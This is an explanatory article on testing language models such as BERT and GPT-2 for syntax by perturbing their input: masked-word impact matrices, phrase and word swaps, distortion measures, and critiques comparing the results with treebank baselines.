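# Testing for syntax in language models by perturbing their input

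## What a perturbation test is and how it bears on syntax

A perturbation test checks what a language model has learned about sentences by changing them. Researchers mask, swap, replace, move or delete words in an ordinary sentence in a controlled way, then measure how far the change shifts the model's representation of the sentence, which consists of the vectors of numbers the model computes for the words. Syntax is the system by which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. If a change that breaks a sentence's syntactic structure shifts the vectors more than a matched change that preserves it, the representation is sensitive to syntax.

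There is reason to expect a language model to learn some syntax, although this isn't obvious. Developers train it to predict words and don't give it parses, but those predictions can depend on syntax. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but the chef is the one without food. A model that gets this right will predict that the chef stocks up and goes back to the restaurant, while one that gets it wrong will predict a trip to another store.

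Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used BERT, which Google released in 2018, or one of its close relatives. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in models of this general type, and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and the findings may not hold for current systems.

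### Parse trees and how to score them

Linguists write down the structure of a sentence as a tree, and two sorts of tree are in common use. A constituency tree groups words into units, called constituents, which nest inside larger units. For "The students saw a movie after class" it looks like this:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase: The students
└── verb phrase
    ├── saw
    ├── noun phrase: a movie
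    └── prepositional phrase: after class
```

A dependency tree has no phrases in it. It links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and the main verb sits at the top:

```
saw
├── students
│   └── The
├── movie
│   └── a
└── after
    └── class
```

(Some schemes make "class" the head of "after" instead. Nothing below turns on it.)

In either tree, the tree distance between two words is the number of steps from one to the other. "Movie" and "after" are neighbours in the sentence, but they are two steps apart in the dependency tree, where the path between them runs through "saw". In the constituency tree they are four steps apart, because the path goes up out of one phrase and down into another, while "a" and "movie", which share a phrase, are two steps apart.

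A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have parsed by hand. Researchers in this area often use the Penn Treebank of English, whose usual training portion has about 40,000 sentences. They compare a machine's tree with the treebank's, usually by F1 score for constituency trees. For example, a crude guess might group every word with everything to its right: [The [students [saw [a [movie [after class]]]]]]. Excluding the whole sentence, which every tree contains, the guess has five constituents and the correct tree has four ("the students", "saw a movie after class", "a movie", "after class"). Two match, so the guess has a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/4, and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 44 out of 100. Since a rule that doesn't depend on the words can score fairly high, an F1 score means little without that rule's score on the same sentences for comparison.

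Researchers score a dependency tree by the share of words given the correct head, called the unlabelled attachment score (UAS). Another crude rule makes each word depend on the word to its right. It finds the correct head for "The", "students" and "a", three words of seven, so its UAS is 43%. Many experiments recover which words are linked but not which word in each pair is the head, so researchers score them with the undirected version, UUAS. The link between "after" and "class" now counts as correct, so the rule finds four of the tree's six links, a UUAS of 67%.

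### The tests linguists apply by hand

To test whether a phrase such as "after class" is a unit, linguists alter the sentence and ask a speaker whether the result is still good. Several of the experiments on language models imitate these constituency tests directly. An asterisk marks a sentence that speakers reject.

| Test | "after class" | "movie after" |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution by one short word | The students saw a movie then. | *The students saw a it class. |
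| Standing alone as an answer | When did they see a movie? After class. | No question has this answer. |
| Movement to the front | After class the students saw a movie. | *Movie after the students saw a class. |
| Deletion | The students saw a movie. | The students saw a class. |

The last cell shows how rough the tests are. "Movie after" is not a constituent, yet deleting it leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. A real constituent can also fail a test. "Saw a movie after class" is a verb phrase, and "did" can replace it, but English speakers won't move it to the front as it stands. In *Identifying phrases*, the open textbook chapter that the example sentence comes from, Anderson, Bjorkman and colleagues advise students to trust that a string is a constituent once it has passed two of their four tests. Their tests use the construction "It was … that …" instead of deletion.

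Whether a string is a constituent depends on the sentence it appears in. The pronoun "it" can replace "a movie" in "The students saw a movie after class", but not in "The students saw a movie about dinosaurs". "The students saw it about dinosaurs" is ungrammatical because the constituent there is "a movie about dinosaurs". An experimenter can therefore keep the words "a movie" fixed and vary only their place in the parse.

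### How a model represents a sentence

BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The network first looks up a vector for each word in the sentence and adds to it a vector that marks the word's position. At this stage, layer 0, the vector for "movie" contains nothing about the words around it. Each later layer then computes a new vector for every word by mixing in the vectors of other words. In simplified form, the vector of word $i$ at layer $l$ is

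$$x_i^{(l)} = f\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, V x_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

where $V$ is a matrix that the model learned in training, $f$ is a small network, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one and fix how much word $j$ contributes to word $i$. The model computes the weights afresh for each sentence. In practice each layer runs several such mixtures side by side, twelve of them in the standard small version of BERT, which has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

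A sentence of seven words gives seven vectors at every layer. From layer 1 upwards, each vector may depend on the whole sentence, so a perturbation in one place can change the vector of an unperturbed word. The model splits rare words into pieces, and researchers usually average the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word.

How far the effect of a perturbation can spread depends on the type of model. BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words in a text from the context on both sides. GPT and the chat systems that descend from it are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. In these models, the vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it. If somebody swaps the last two words of a sentence, every vector in BERT may change, whereas in GPT the vectors of the earlier words stay the same. The same experiment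 therefore measures somewhat different things in the two types of model. Few studies compare them. Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of the studies looked only at models of BERT's type, 28% only at autoregressive ones, and 13% at both.

### Trained probes and the objection to them

Before perturbation tests, the standard way to look for syntax in these vectors was to train a second, much smaller model, called a probe. The probe learns from a treebank to predict some grammatical property from the vectors. The argument is that if it succeeds on new sentences, the property must have been in the vectors.

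The best-known example is the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Their idea was that a tree might be present in the vectors as a set of distances. In the sentence about the chef, "chef" is one step from "was" in the dependency tree and "store" is four steps away, although "store" stands right next to "was". The probe is a single matrix $B$. It transforms the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words and takes the squared distance between the results,

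$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2,$$

and training adjusts $B$ until this number comes as close as possible to the tree distance, over all pairs of words in all training sentences. For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed all the distances and joined the words up by the set of links with the smallest total length. That gives a tree, which they scored against the Penn Treebank.

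With vectors from the fifteenth layer of the larger version of BERT, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links (UUAS). With vectors from ELMo, an older kind of network, it recovered 77.0%. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9% on these sentences. A more informative baseline, an ELMo layer with random weights, reached 59.8%. An untrained network already mixes neighbouring words together, which alone adds about eleven points over the chain of adjacent words; training adds another seventeen. Hewitt and Manning found no gain from letting $B$ use more than 64 to 128 dimensions, although the vectors of ELMo and the larger BERT have 1,024. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method and an extension of it to newer models.

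The probe is trained on thousands of hand-parsed sentences, so some of its ability to recover syntax may come from that training rather than from the language model. In the essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. Nobody would conclude from the network's success that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

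Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "movie", for example, always had label 17. No language model can have learned these labels in advance, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They then compared accuracy on the random labels with accuracy on real parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the first could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising.

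The result was worse for dependency links. The random task here gave each word a fixed rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the random ones.

This objection probably has limited force against the structural probe, which is a single linear map. Hewitt and Manning showed that it can't learn to parse from just any input. On ELMo's layer-0 vectors, which hold no information about context or position, it scored 26.8%, far below the chain baseline. But the answer to "does the model have syntax?" still depends partly on how powerful a probe one picks. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, remarked that a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary parser mainly in what the researcher means to do with it. They also worried that probes rely on the meanings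 of words as well as on structure. Probing has since become less common. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of models like BERT from 2022 and 11 from 2023.

### The steps of the test

Perturbation offered a way to examine the vectors without training a classifier on them, which might memorise the answers. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (Alleman, Mamou and colleagues, 2021) cites Hewitt and Liang's objection and presents perturbation as a complement to probes. It takes the method from neuroscience, where experimenters alter a stimulus and record how the activity of a population of neurons changes. The method still uses the treebank, but only to decide which words to move.

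1. Perturb the sentence. Swapping the constituents "the students" and "a movie" gives "A movie saw the students after class".
2. Realign the words. The vector for "students" in the new sentence goes back beside the vector for "students" in the old one, wherever the word now stands. Without this step the comparison would set "the" against "a" and "students" against "movie", and would mostly record that they are different words.
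3. Measure the distortion, which is the distance between the old vectors and the realigned new ones, at each layer separately.
4. Repeat all this with a control perturbation, a change of the same size and kind that differs in how it treats the parse. Swapping "students saw" with "movie after" gives "The movie after a students saw class". It too moves four words by three places each, but neither string is a constituent.
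5. Run the same comparison on an untrained model, a copy of the network with random weights.

If the control swap distorts a trained model's vectors more than the phrase swap does, and an untrained model shows no such difference, then training has made the representation sensitive to something that differs between the two swaps. Alleman and colleagues found that distortion in untrained models was the same at every layer and for every type of perturbation, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect.

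This does not show that the "something" is syntax. The two example swaps are well matched in length and distance, but the control also puts "a" in front of "students", a pair of words that almost never occurs in English text. A model could react to that pair because it had learned which words tend to appear together, without having learned anything about phrases. The swaps also affect meaning differently, since the phrase swap leaves an odd but understandable sentence and the control swap does not. No single control removes all of these differences, and much of the argument over particular experiments is about which ones the experimenters removed.

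### Sensitivity, encoding and use

If the effect survives good controls, it could be read as supporting any of three claims, and papers in this field easily move from one to another without distinguishing them. The weakest is that the representation is sensitive to syntax, meaning that breaking the parse changes the vectors more than a matched change that preserves it. A stronger claim is that the representation encodes syntax, so that the right method could recover from it which words belong together and how the groups nest. The strongest is that the model uses the syntax it encodes when it predicts words.

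A perturbation test of the kind just described supports the claim that a model is sensitive to syntax, but not that it encodes the syntactic tree. A model's vectors could register where phrases begin and end without registering which phrase sits inside which. Such a model would react more strongly to the control swap, as the test requires, but nobody could rebuild the tree from its vectors. Evidence for encoding would have to show more, for example that the distortion grows step by step with tree distance, or that whole trees reconstructed from the pattern of distortions score well against a treebank.

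*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a critical survey of work on syntax in neural language models, distinguishes properties that a probe has learned from properties present in the representation, and treats whether the model uses them in its own task as a separate question. A model may contain information that never affects its output, in which case a perfect reconstruction of the parse would reveal nothing about how the model predicts the next word.

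Perturbing the input does not close this gap, because moving words changes more than the parse. It also changes the sentence's meaning, each word's neighbours and the words' positions, and any of these might be what changed the prediction. To show that a model uses syntax, researchers have to edit the part of its internal vectors that seems to hold the syntax, and see whether the predictions change accordingly. Such work is still uncommon. Graichen and colleagues found interventional methods in only 19% of studies.

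## Masking two words at a time to measure their influence on each other

Masking a word leaves the other words in place. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used masking to measure how much each word in a sentence affects what BERT predicts for each of the others, and tried to build parse trees from the measurements. They designed the method with Hewitt and Liang's objection to probes in mind, and no part of it is trained on a treebank.

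Take the sentence "Students saw old movies", and suppose the question is how much "movies" affects "saw". The experimenter first replaces "saw" with the mask, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, and records the vector BERT computes at that position. With "saw" hidden, this vector depends only on what the other three words suggest about the gap. The experimenter then masks "movies" as well and records the vector at the position of "saw" again. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of "movies" on "saw". In general, the impact of word $j$ on word $i$ is

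$$f(i,j) = \lVert h_i^{(i)} - h_i^{(i,j)} \rVert$$

where $h_i^{(i)}$ is BERT's output vector for word $i$ with only that word masked, and $h_i^{(i,j)}$ is its vector with both words masked. Doing this for every pair gives the impact matrix. These numbers are invented:

| Vector measured at | "Students" also masked | "saw" also masked | "old" also masked | "movies" also masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
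| Students | – | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| saw | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| old | 1 | 3 | – | 8 |
| movies | 2 | 6 | 7 | – |

The matrix need not be symmetric. Here "saw" has an impact of 6 on "Students", which has an impact of only 4 on "saw".

This design has no control perturbation. It compares each pair of words with the other pairs in the same sentence, which differ in how close together the words are and how related their meanings are, as well as in how they are connected in the parse. Most of the later criticism concerns this lack of a control.

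In one respect, though, masking is a milder perturbation than shuffling, because BERT was trained on masked text. Its developers picked 15% of the words in each text at random, replaced 80% of those with the mask, and had the model predict the originals. Shuffled sentences are not ordinary input for BERT, so a large distortion after a shuffle may partly be a reaction to strange input of any kind.

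The advantage shrinks in short sentences. Two masks hide about a tenth of a typical 21-word sentence but half of "Students saw old movies", a rate BERT wasn't trained on. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) used BERT to score different arrangements of the same words at masking rates up to 100%. At least two arrangements got different scores in each of the 1,000 texts, so BERT's predictions don't collapse under heavy masking, though they may be inaccurate.

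### From the matrix to a tree

To get a dependency tree, Wu and colleagues assumed that a word's head has a large impact on it. They looked for the tree with the highest total impact, because picking the largest number in each row may not produce a tree. In the invented matrix, picking this way would make "movies" the head of "old" and "old" the head of "movies", with neither attached to the rest of the sentence. If "saw" is the root (the word at the top), the best tree makes "saw" the head of "Students" (6) and "movies" (6), and "movies" the head of "old" (8). This tree is correct and has a total impact of 20.

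Two standard algorithms can do this search. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm considers every possible tree, while the Eisner algorithm considers only trees whose links don't cross when drawn above the sentence. The Eisner algorithm suits English because correct English parses seldom have crossing links. The impact matrix doesn't identify the root, so Wu and colleagues supplied the correct one from the treebank. They did the same for their baselines and acknowledged that doing so might raise the scores slightly.

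To find constituents, they split the sentence in two, then kept splitting the parts until only single words remained. They placed each cut so that words on the same side had a high average impact on each other and words on opposite sides had a low one. In the invented matrix, the string "saw old movies" can be cut in two places. A cut after "saw" gives an average impact of 7.5 within "old movies" and 4 across the cut. A cut after "old" gives 2.5 within "saw old" and 6.5 across the cut. The method therefore cuts after "saw", which correctly keeps the phrase "old movies" together.

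The version behind their main results also separates the first word on the right-hand side of each cut from everything that follows it. This rule favours right-branching trees, in which each word groups with everything to its right. English trees tend to have that shape. Without the rule, the F1 score on full-length sentences drops by 0.9.

### Results against the baselines

Wu and colleagues tested dependency trees on 7,422 short sentences from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank and on PUD, a treebank with 1,000 longer English sentences. They report the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), which is the percentage of words assigned the correct head.

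| Method | Short Wall Street Journal sentences | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Impact matrix, Eisner algorithm | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Impact matrix, Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Drop in the hidden word's probability instead of distance, Eisner algorithm | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Each word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Each word depends on the previous one | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| Untrained BERT, Eisner algorithm | 16.9 | 10.2 |

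Training clearly makes a large difference, since the same procedure recovers almost nothing from a BERT with random weights. The comparison with the next-word rule is much less impressive. The best variant beats it by nine points on short sentences and by less than seven on PUD, where the other two variants fall slightly below it. Wu and colleagues themselves concluded that the links BERT had learned were mostly simple and local. spaCy, a parser trained on treebanks, has a reported UAS of 94.5 on the Penn Treebank. Nevertheless, the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the trees from the impact matrix as highly accurate.

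The gap on PUD widens to 52.1 against 39.9 when the score ignores direction (UUAS). The method therefore often links the right two words but takes the wrong one as the head.

The constituency result is weaker. On full-length Wall Street Journal sentences, the recursive splitting reached an F1 score of 42.1, against 39.8 for a purely right-branching tree. The method found more of the noun phrases (44.6% against 25.0%) and prepositional phrases (50.6% against 42.4%), but far fewer of the verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%). English verb phrases usually run to the end of their clause, so a right-branching tree captures most of them automatically.

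Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) re-examined this result in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* and found even weaker evidence of syntax. The method's trees scored an F1 of 42.1 against the treebank but 56.1 against right-branching trees, so they resemble the right-branching baseline more than the correct parses. With random vectors, the splitting procedure still scored 29.7 against the treebank. BERT's vectors add twelve points, but some of that gain may come from making the trees more right-branching.

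They also used neighbouring words to test the assumption that impact reflects constituency. If it does, impact should be low between neighbours separated by a boundary between two large constituents, so it should correlate strongly and negatively with the height in the tree at which the two words join. The correlations they found were weak and positive, between about 0.15 and 0.37.

### Nearness, collocation and meaning

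A word can affect the prediction of another for reasons that have little to do with the parse, most obviously because the two are close together. In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) used the same two masked sentences but measured the change in the log probability of the hidden word, which shows how much one word helps to predict the other, given the rest of the sentence. The trees they built from BERT recovered 46% of the treebank's links, slightly fewer than the 49% recovered by linking neighbours. BERT's trees found 72% of the links between adjacent words but only 21% of the longer ones (random trees find 34% and 10%). Links between neighbours make up 72% of BERT's trees, compared with 49% of the treebank's.

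Hoover and colleagues also built trees from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, without using their order. Those trees recovered 39% of the links. Random trees recover 22% and BERT's trees 46%, so a model could achieve most of BERT's improvement over chance using collocation alone. This doesn't prove that BERT relies on collocation.

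Wu and colleagues' distance measure does better than log probability. Hoover and colleagues compared the two on PUD, where distance gave a UUAS of 52 and log probability gave 43, although the two figures come from different versions of BERT. A vector contains more information than the probability of one word, and some of that extra information may well be syntactic.

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, reached a more favourable view with a similar measure. They averaged over many words that BERT might put in the two gaps, which makes the result depend less on the particular words in the sentence. On sentences of up to ten words, this raised the UUAS from 52.4 to 58.7, compared with 54.1 for linking neighbouring words. Nearness can't account for the difference, because their trees contained 59% of verb-object links, compared with 30% for the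 neighbour rule, and 43% of the links between the two sides of an "and" or "or", compared with 8%.

In a phrase with "either … or", Zhang and Hashimoto's method linked "or" to "either" instead of the word given in the treebank. This counts as an error against the treebank, but the link is sound as a measurement of influence, because "either" is a strong clue that "or" is coming. Zhang and Hashimoto regard such cases as natural differences in the definition of dependence.

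*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens et al., 2024) measures how strongly two words interact by removing them from a text separately and then together, and comparing the joint effect on the model's predictions with the sum of the separate effects. To separate the influence of syntax from that of distance, it compares only pairs that are equally far apart in the text. In BERT, pairs closer together in the dependency tree interacted more strongly, which is fairly good evidence that BERT is sensitive to syntax. The relationship was weaker in the autoregressive GPT-2. But word position had the largest effect in both models, and words within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" also interacted more than average, at least in BERT, so collocation has an effect of its own.

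Distance between words also affects the results of methods other than masking. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on five models, including the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, the share of links between words that the probes recovered fell steeply over the first few words of distance, then levelled off.

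An impact matrix is also useful outside the study of syntax. Diffusion language models write by filling in masked words, several at a time, and they make errors when two words filled in together depend on each other. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026) give the example "1 + □ = □", where the arithmetic makes each blank depend heavily on the other. In *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, they estimate how much revealing each masked word would change the prediction for every other, and fill in together only words that have little influence on one another. This made a seven-billion-parameter model about twice as fast without loss of accuracy.

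### Whether BERT has a syntax of its own

Reviewers of *Perturbed Masking* called the results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that the scores are a lower bound on how well BERT can parse without supervision, and that a better method might extract more. That is reasonable, but rules that ignore the words score nearly as well, so the bound isn't very informative.

They also replied, more boldly, that BERT "has learned its own syntax", which needn't match the one linguists designed. They pointed out that some of the mismatches with the treebank are valid analyses. In "It closed on Sunday", their method makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the treebank chooses "Sunday". Some annotation schemes also choose "on", but the evidence is mixed. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) used trained probes to compare how well the two kinds of scheme fit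 BERT and ELMo. The scheme that makes "Sunday" the head fitted better overall, and its advantage was among the clearest for prepositions.

The larger problem is that no score could count against such a claim if agreement with the treebank shows that BERT has learned syntax and disagreement shows that it has learned a different syntax. One way to make the claim testable is to ask whether the mismatches make sense under any theory of grammar, as Buder-Gröndahl (2024) did in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*. After reproducing the PUD scores exactly, Buder-Gröndahl compared BERT's trees with the treebank's word by word and found that 58% of words had different heads.

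The defence explains the mismatches for prepositions and some possessives, but not most of the others. In 35% of them, the method attached the word to the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. In "this will put new limits on …", for example, it made "new" depend on "put" instead of "limits", which no established theory of adjectives allows. The problem was worst in embedded clauses. The method disagreed with the treebank on 24% of the root's subjects, but on 92% of the subjects of clauses like "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies". A preference for nearby heads doesn't explain this, since heads were on average slightly further away in BERT's trees than in the treebank (3.66 words against 3.52). Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb is informative about many words in a sentence, so masking it changes many of their vectors. Supplying the correct root may also have contributed.

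Wu and colleagues also tried to show that BERT's trees are useful whether or not linguists would accept them. They used a sentiment task in which a classifier judges a review's opinion of one thing. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the opinion of the salads is positive. The classifier gives more weight to words that are close to that thing in a tree, so they could swap trees and compare accuracy. On laptop reviews, BERT's trees gave 76.0%, spaCy's 76.1% and a simple chain of neighbouring words 74.4%. On restaurant reviews the figures were 81.2%, 81.0% and 80.8%, and a version with only word positions and no tree scored 81.1%. The restaurant differences are too small to mean much.

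Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Does syntax matter?*, repeated the comparison with three classifiers and also extracted trees from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Trees from the two models performed about as well as the chains and usually worse than a parser's trees. About 70% of the links in the models' trees joined neighbouring words. Dai and colleagues then trained RoBERTa further on the sentiment task and extracted its trees again. These beat the parser's trees by about 1.1 points on average, and they tended to attach the thing being reviewed directly to the words of praise or complaint. The trees had become more useful by reflecting sentiment, so success on this task is poor evidence that a tree reflects syntax.

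## Swapping phrases and neighbouring words in BERT

Wu and colleagues' masking experiment had no control perturbation. Swapping words makes one possible, because an experimenter can move the same number of words while either keeping phrases whole or breaking them up. Alleman and colleagues did this in 2021 with the standard small version of BERT and sentences from the Penn Treebank. In three experiments, they shuffled a sentence in blocks of one to seven words, swapped two phrases (or two equally long strings that weren't phrases), and swapped two neighbouring words from the same phrase or from different ones. Only the neighbouring-word swaps could show more than sensitivity to phrase boundaries.

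### The distortion measure

At a given layer, BERT represents a sentence as a table of numbers, with a row for each word and a column for each of 768 features. A 20-word sentence gives 15,360 numbers. Let $X$ be the table for the original sentence and $\tilde X$ the table for the perturbed one.

Alleman and colleagues first standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the whole Penn Treebank and dividing by its standard deviation. A feature that usually varies by tens then counts for no more than one that varies by hundredths. This turns $X$ and $\tilde X$ into $Z$ and $\tilde Z$. Next they realign the words by undoing the permutation. If the matrix $P$ stands for the reordering, its inverse $P^{-1}$ puts the rows back. Then they take the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, or ordinary straight-line distance applied to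 a whole table. Finally they divide by $\sqrt{Td}$, where $T$ is the number of words and $d$ the number of features, because otherwise longer sentences would score higher just for containing more numbers. The distortion is

$$D = \frac{\lVert Z - P^{-1}\tilde Z \rVert_F}{\sqrt{Td}}.$$

Here is an invented case with two words and two features, in which "Students slept" becomes "Slept students".

| Word | Vector in the original | Vector after the swap | Difference |
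|---|---|---|---|
| students | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| slept | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.1, 1.0) | (−0.4, 0.0) |

The squared differences add up to 0.36 and $Td$ is 4, so the distortion is $\sqrt{0.36/4} = 0.3$. Without undoing the permutation, the calculation would compare "students" with "slept" and give 0.89 for the same vectors.

A distortion near $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, means that the new representation is about as far from the old one as a random one would be. Standardising gives every entry in both tables a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the difference between two unrelated entries has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The $Td$ squared differences then add up to about $2Td$, and dividing by $Td$ and taking the square root gives $\sqrt 2$. If the old and new entries have a correlation of $r$, the same argument gives a distortion of roughly $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, so a distortion of 1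 corresponds to a correlation of one half.

Small perturbations should give distortions well below 1.41, because the measure averages over every word. For example, if swapping two neighbouring words in a 25-word sentence replaced both of their vectors with random ones and left the other 23 unchanged, the distortion would be only $\sqrt{(2 \times 2)/25} = 0.4$.

### Dominant dimensions and the choice of distance

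Without standardising, the experiment could have measured something quite different. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined cosine similarity, a common measure based on the angle between two vectors, in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, between one and five of the 768 dimensions largely determined which words were similar. When they removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. At layer 0, removing one dimension made almost no difference.

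They reached similar conclusions about Euclidean distance, which the distortion measure uses. The dominant dimensions responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. An unstandardised distance could therefore mostly reflect punctuation and position, which would be particularly misleading in an experiment that moves words around.

Standardising each dimension worked best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tried. It brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in every layer except BERT's early ones. Since Alleman and colleagues also standardised, the objection does little to weaken their main results.

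They also repeated the block shuffles and phrase swaps with other measures and saw the same patterns. One was canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of features that correlate best between two sets of vectors. It needs so many samples that they had to pool 400 sentences, and it can't score sentences individually. Another was the correlation between the two tables after flattening each into one list of numbers. They don't mention standardising the features first, so a few dimensions may dominate this correlation. They don't report using other measures for the neighbouring-word swaps.

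Standardising also has a drawback, because it gives every feature equal weight whether or not the model relies on it. This probably does little harm in GPT-2 and XLNet, where setting the dominant dimensions to zero barely changed the models' predictions, but it might do more in newer models. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined eight autoregressive models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral. Each had between 4 and 38 extreme dimensions in its last layer, out of several thousand. Setting them to zero cut the Qwen model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. In five of the eight models, the extreme dimensions helped to predict frequent words such as "the".

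Repeating the swap test on such a model therefore means choosing between a raw distance, which a few dimensions may dominate, and a standardised one, which gives those dimensions very little weight even though the model depends on them. Comparing distortions between models is also risky. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly the variance of the vectors is spread over directions in eight open models. It was much less even in the three-billion-parameter Qwen than in the seven-billion-parameter Mistral, although the two scored about the same on a reasoning benchmark. Standardising each feature separately doesn't remove this kind of difference, because a direction can combine many features.

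### Shuffling blocks of words

In the first experiment, Alleman and colleagues cut each sentence into blocks of $n$ words from left to right and shuffled the blocks, with $n$ ranging from 1 to 7. One of their examples is "The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit" (the treebank treats "'s" as a separate word). It became "The market 's gloomy outlook in pessimism reflects the Detroit" with blocks of three, and "the gloomy outlook in Detroit The market 's pessimism reflects" with blocks of five.

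About the same number of words change position at every block size, but larger blocks leave more words beside their old neighbours. The shuffle in blocks of three separates three of the sentence's nine pairs of neighbouring words, and the shuffle in blocks of five separates only one.

Shuffling single words distorted BERT's vectors from the early layers on, while shuffling large blocks left the early layers almost unchanged and distorted only the deeper ones. This suggests that a word's vector depends mainly on its close neighbours in the early layers and on more and more of the sentence in deeper layers. A word in the middle of a five-word block keeps its old neighbours, so its vector would change little in the early layers.

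Shuffled sentences are unlike ordinary text, but a method that changes the input less leads to the same conclusion. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced one word in a 600-word passage with another plausible word and measured how the effect on GPT-2 varied with distance from that word. It always faded, but more slowly in later layers. They found the same in LLaMA and RoBERTa.

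*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (2022) found evidence that word order matters in BERT and GPT-2. It used sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where the word order contradicts the roles one would guess from the words alone. In both models, the early layers mostly reflected the words themselves, and word order shaped the later ones.

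These results show how much of the sentence a layer uses but nothing about phrases, because the block shuffle cuts the sentence every few words regardless of where phrases end.

### Swapping two phrases

For the second experiment, Alleman and colleagues defined a phrase as a constituent with no other constituent inside it. "The market 's" and "the gloomy outlook" both qualify. The control perturbation swaps two strings of the same lengths that cut across phrase boundaries. In the Detroit sentence, the two perturbations could look like this:

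| Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap "The market 's" and "the gloomy outlook" | the gloomy outlook pessimism reflects The market 's in Detroit |
| Swap "market 's pessimism" and "gloomy outlook in" | The gloomy outlook in reflects the market 's pessimism Detroit |

Each swap moves six words by five places. Neither result is grammatical, because a possessive like "the market's" can't go everywhere other noun phrases can. A phrase swap guarantees only that the words of each phrase stay together. Many phrase swaps also leave the sentence grammatical, but the experiment doesn't compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

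Phrase swaps distorted BERT's vectors less than the control swaps did, both for the swapped words and for the other words in the sentence. The result for the other words means that breaking up a phrase in one part of a sentence affects how BERT represents the rest.

The two kinds of swap still differ in several ways. Alleman and colleagues matched the lengths of the swapped strings but don't report matching the distance between them. A control swap can also separate neighbours inside a phrase, such as "The" and "market", so the result might reflect only how familiar the word pairs are. Their control for this, described below, covers swaps of neighbouring words but not of phrases.

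Swapping verb phrases caused more distortion than swapping noun phrases. Alleman and colleagues noted that verb phrases are usually longer, so they used a regression to remove the effect of length, and a strong difference remained in the middle layers. It is unclear which verb phrases this result covers, because their definition excludes any verb phrase that contains a noun phrase or a prepositional phrase. That rules out most English verb phrases, including "reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit". If they followed this definition, the result applies only to the rather unusual verb phrases that remain.

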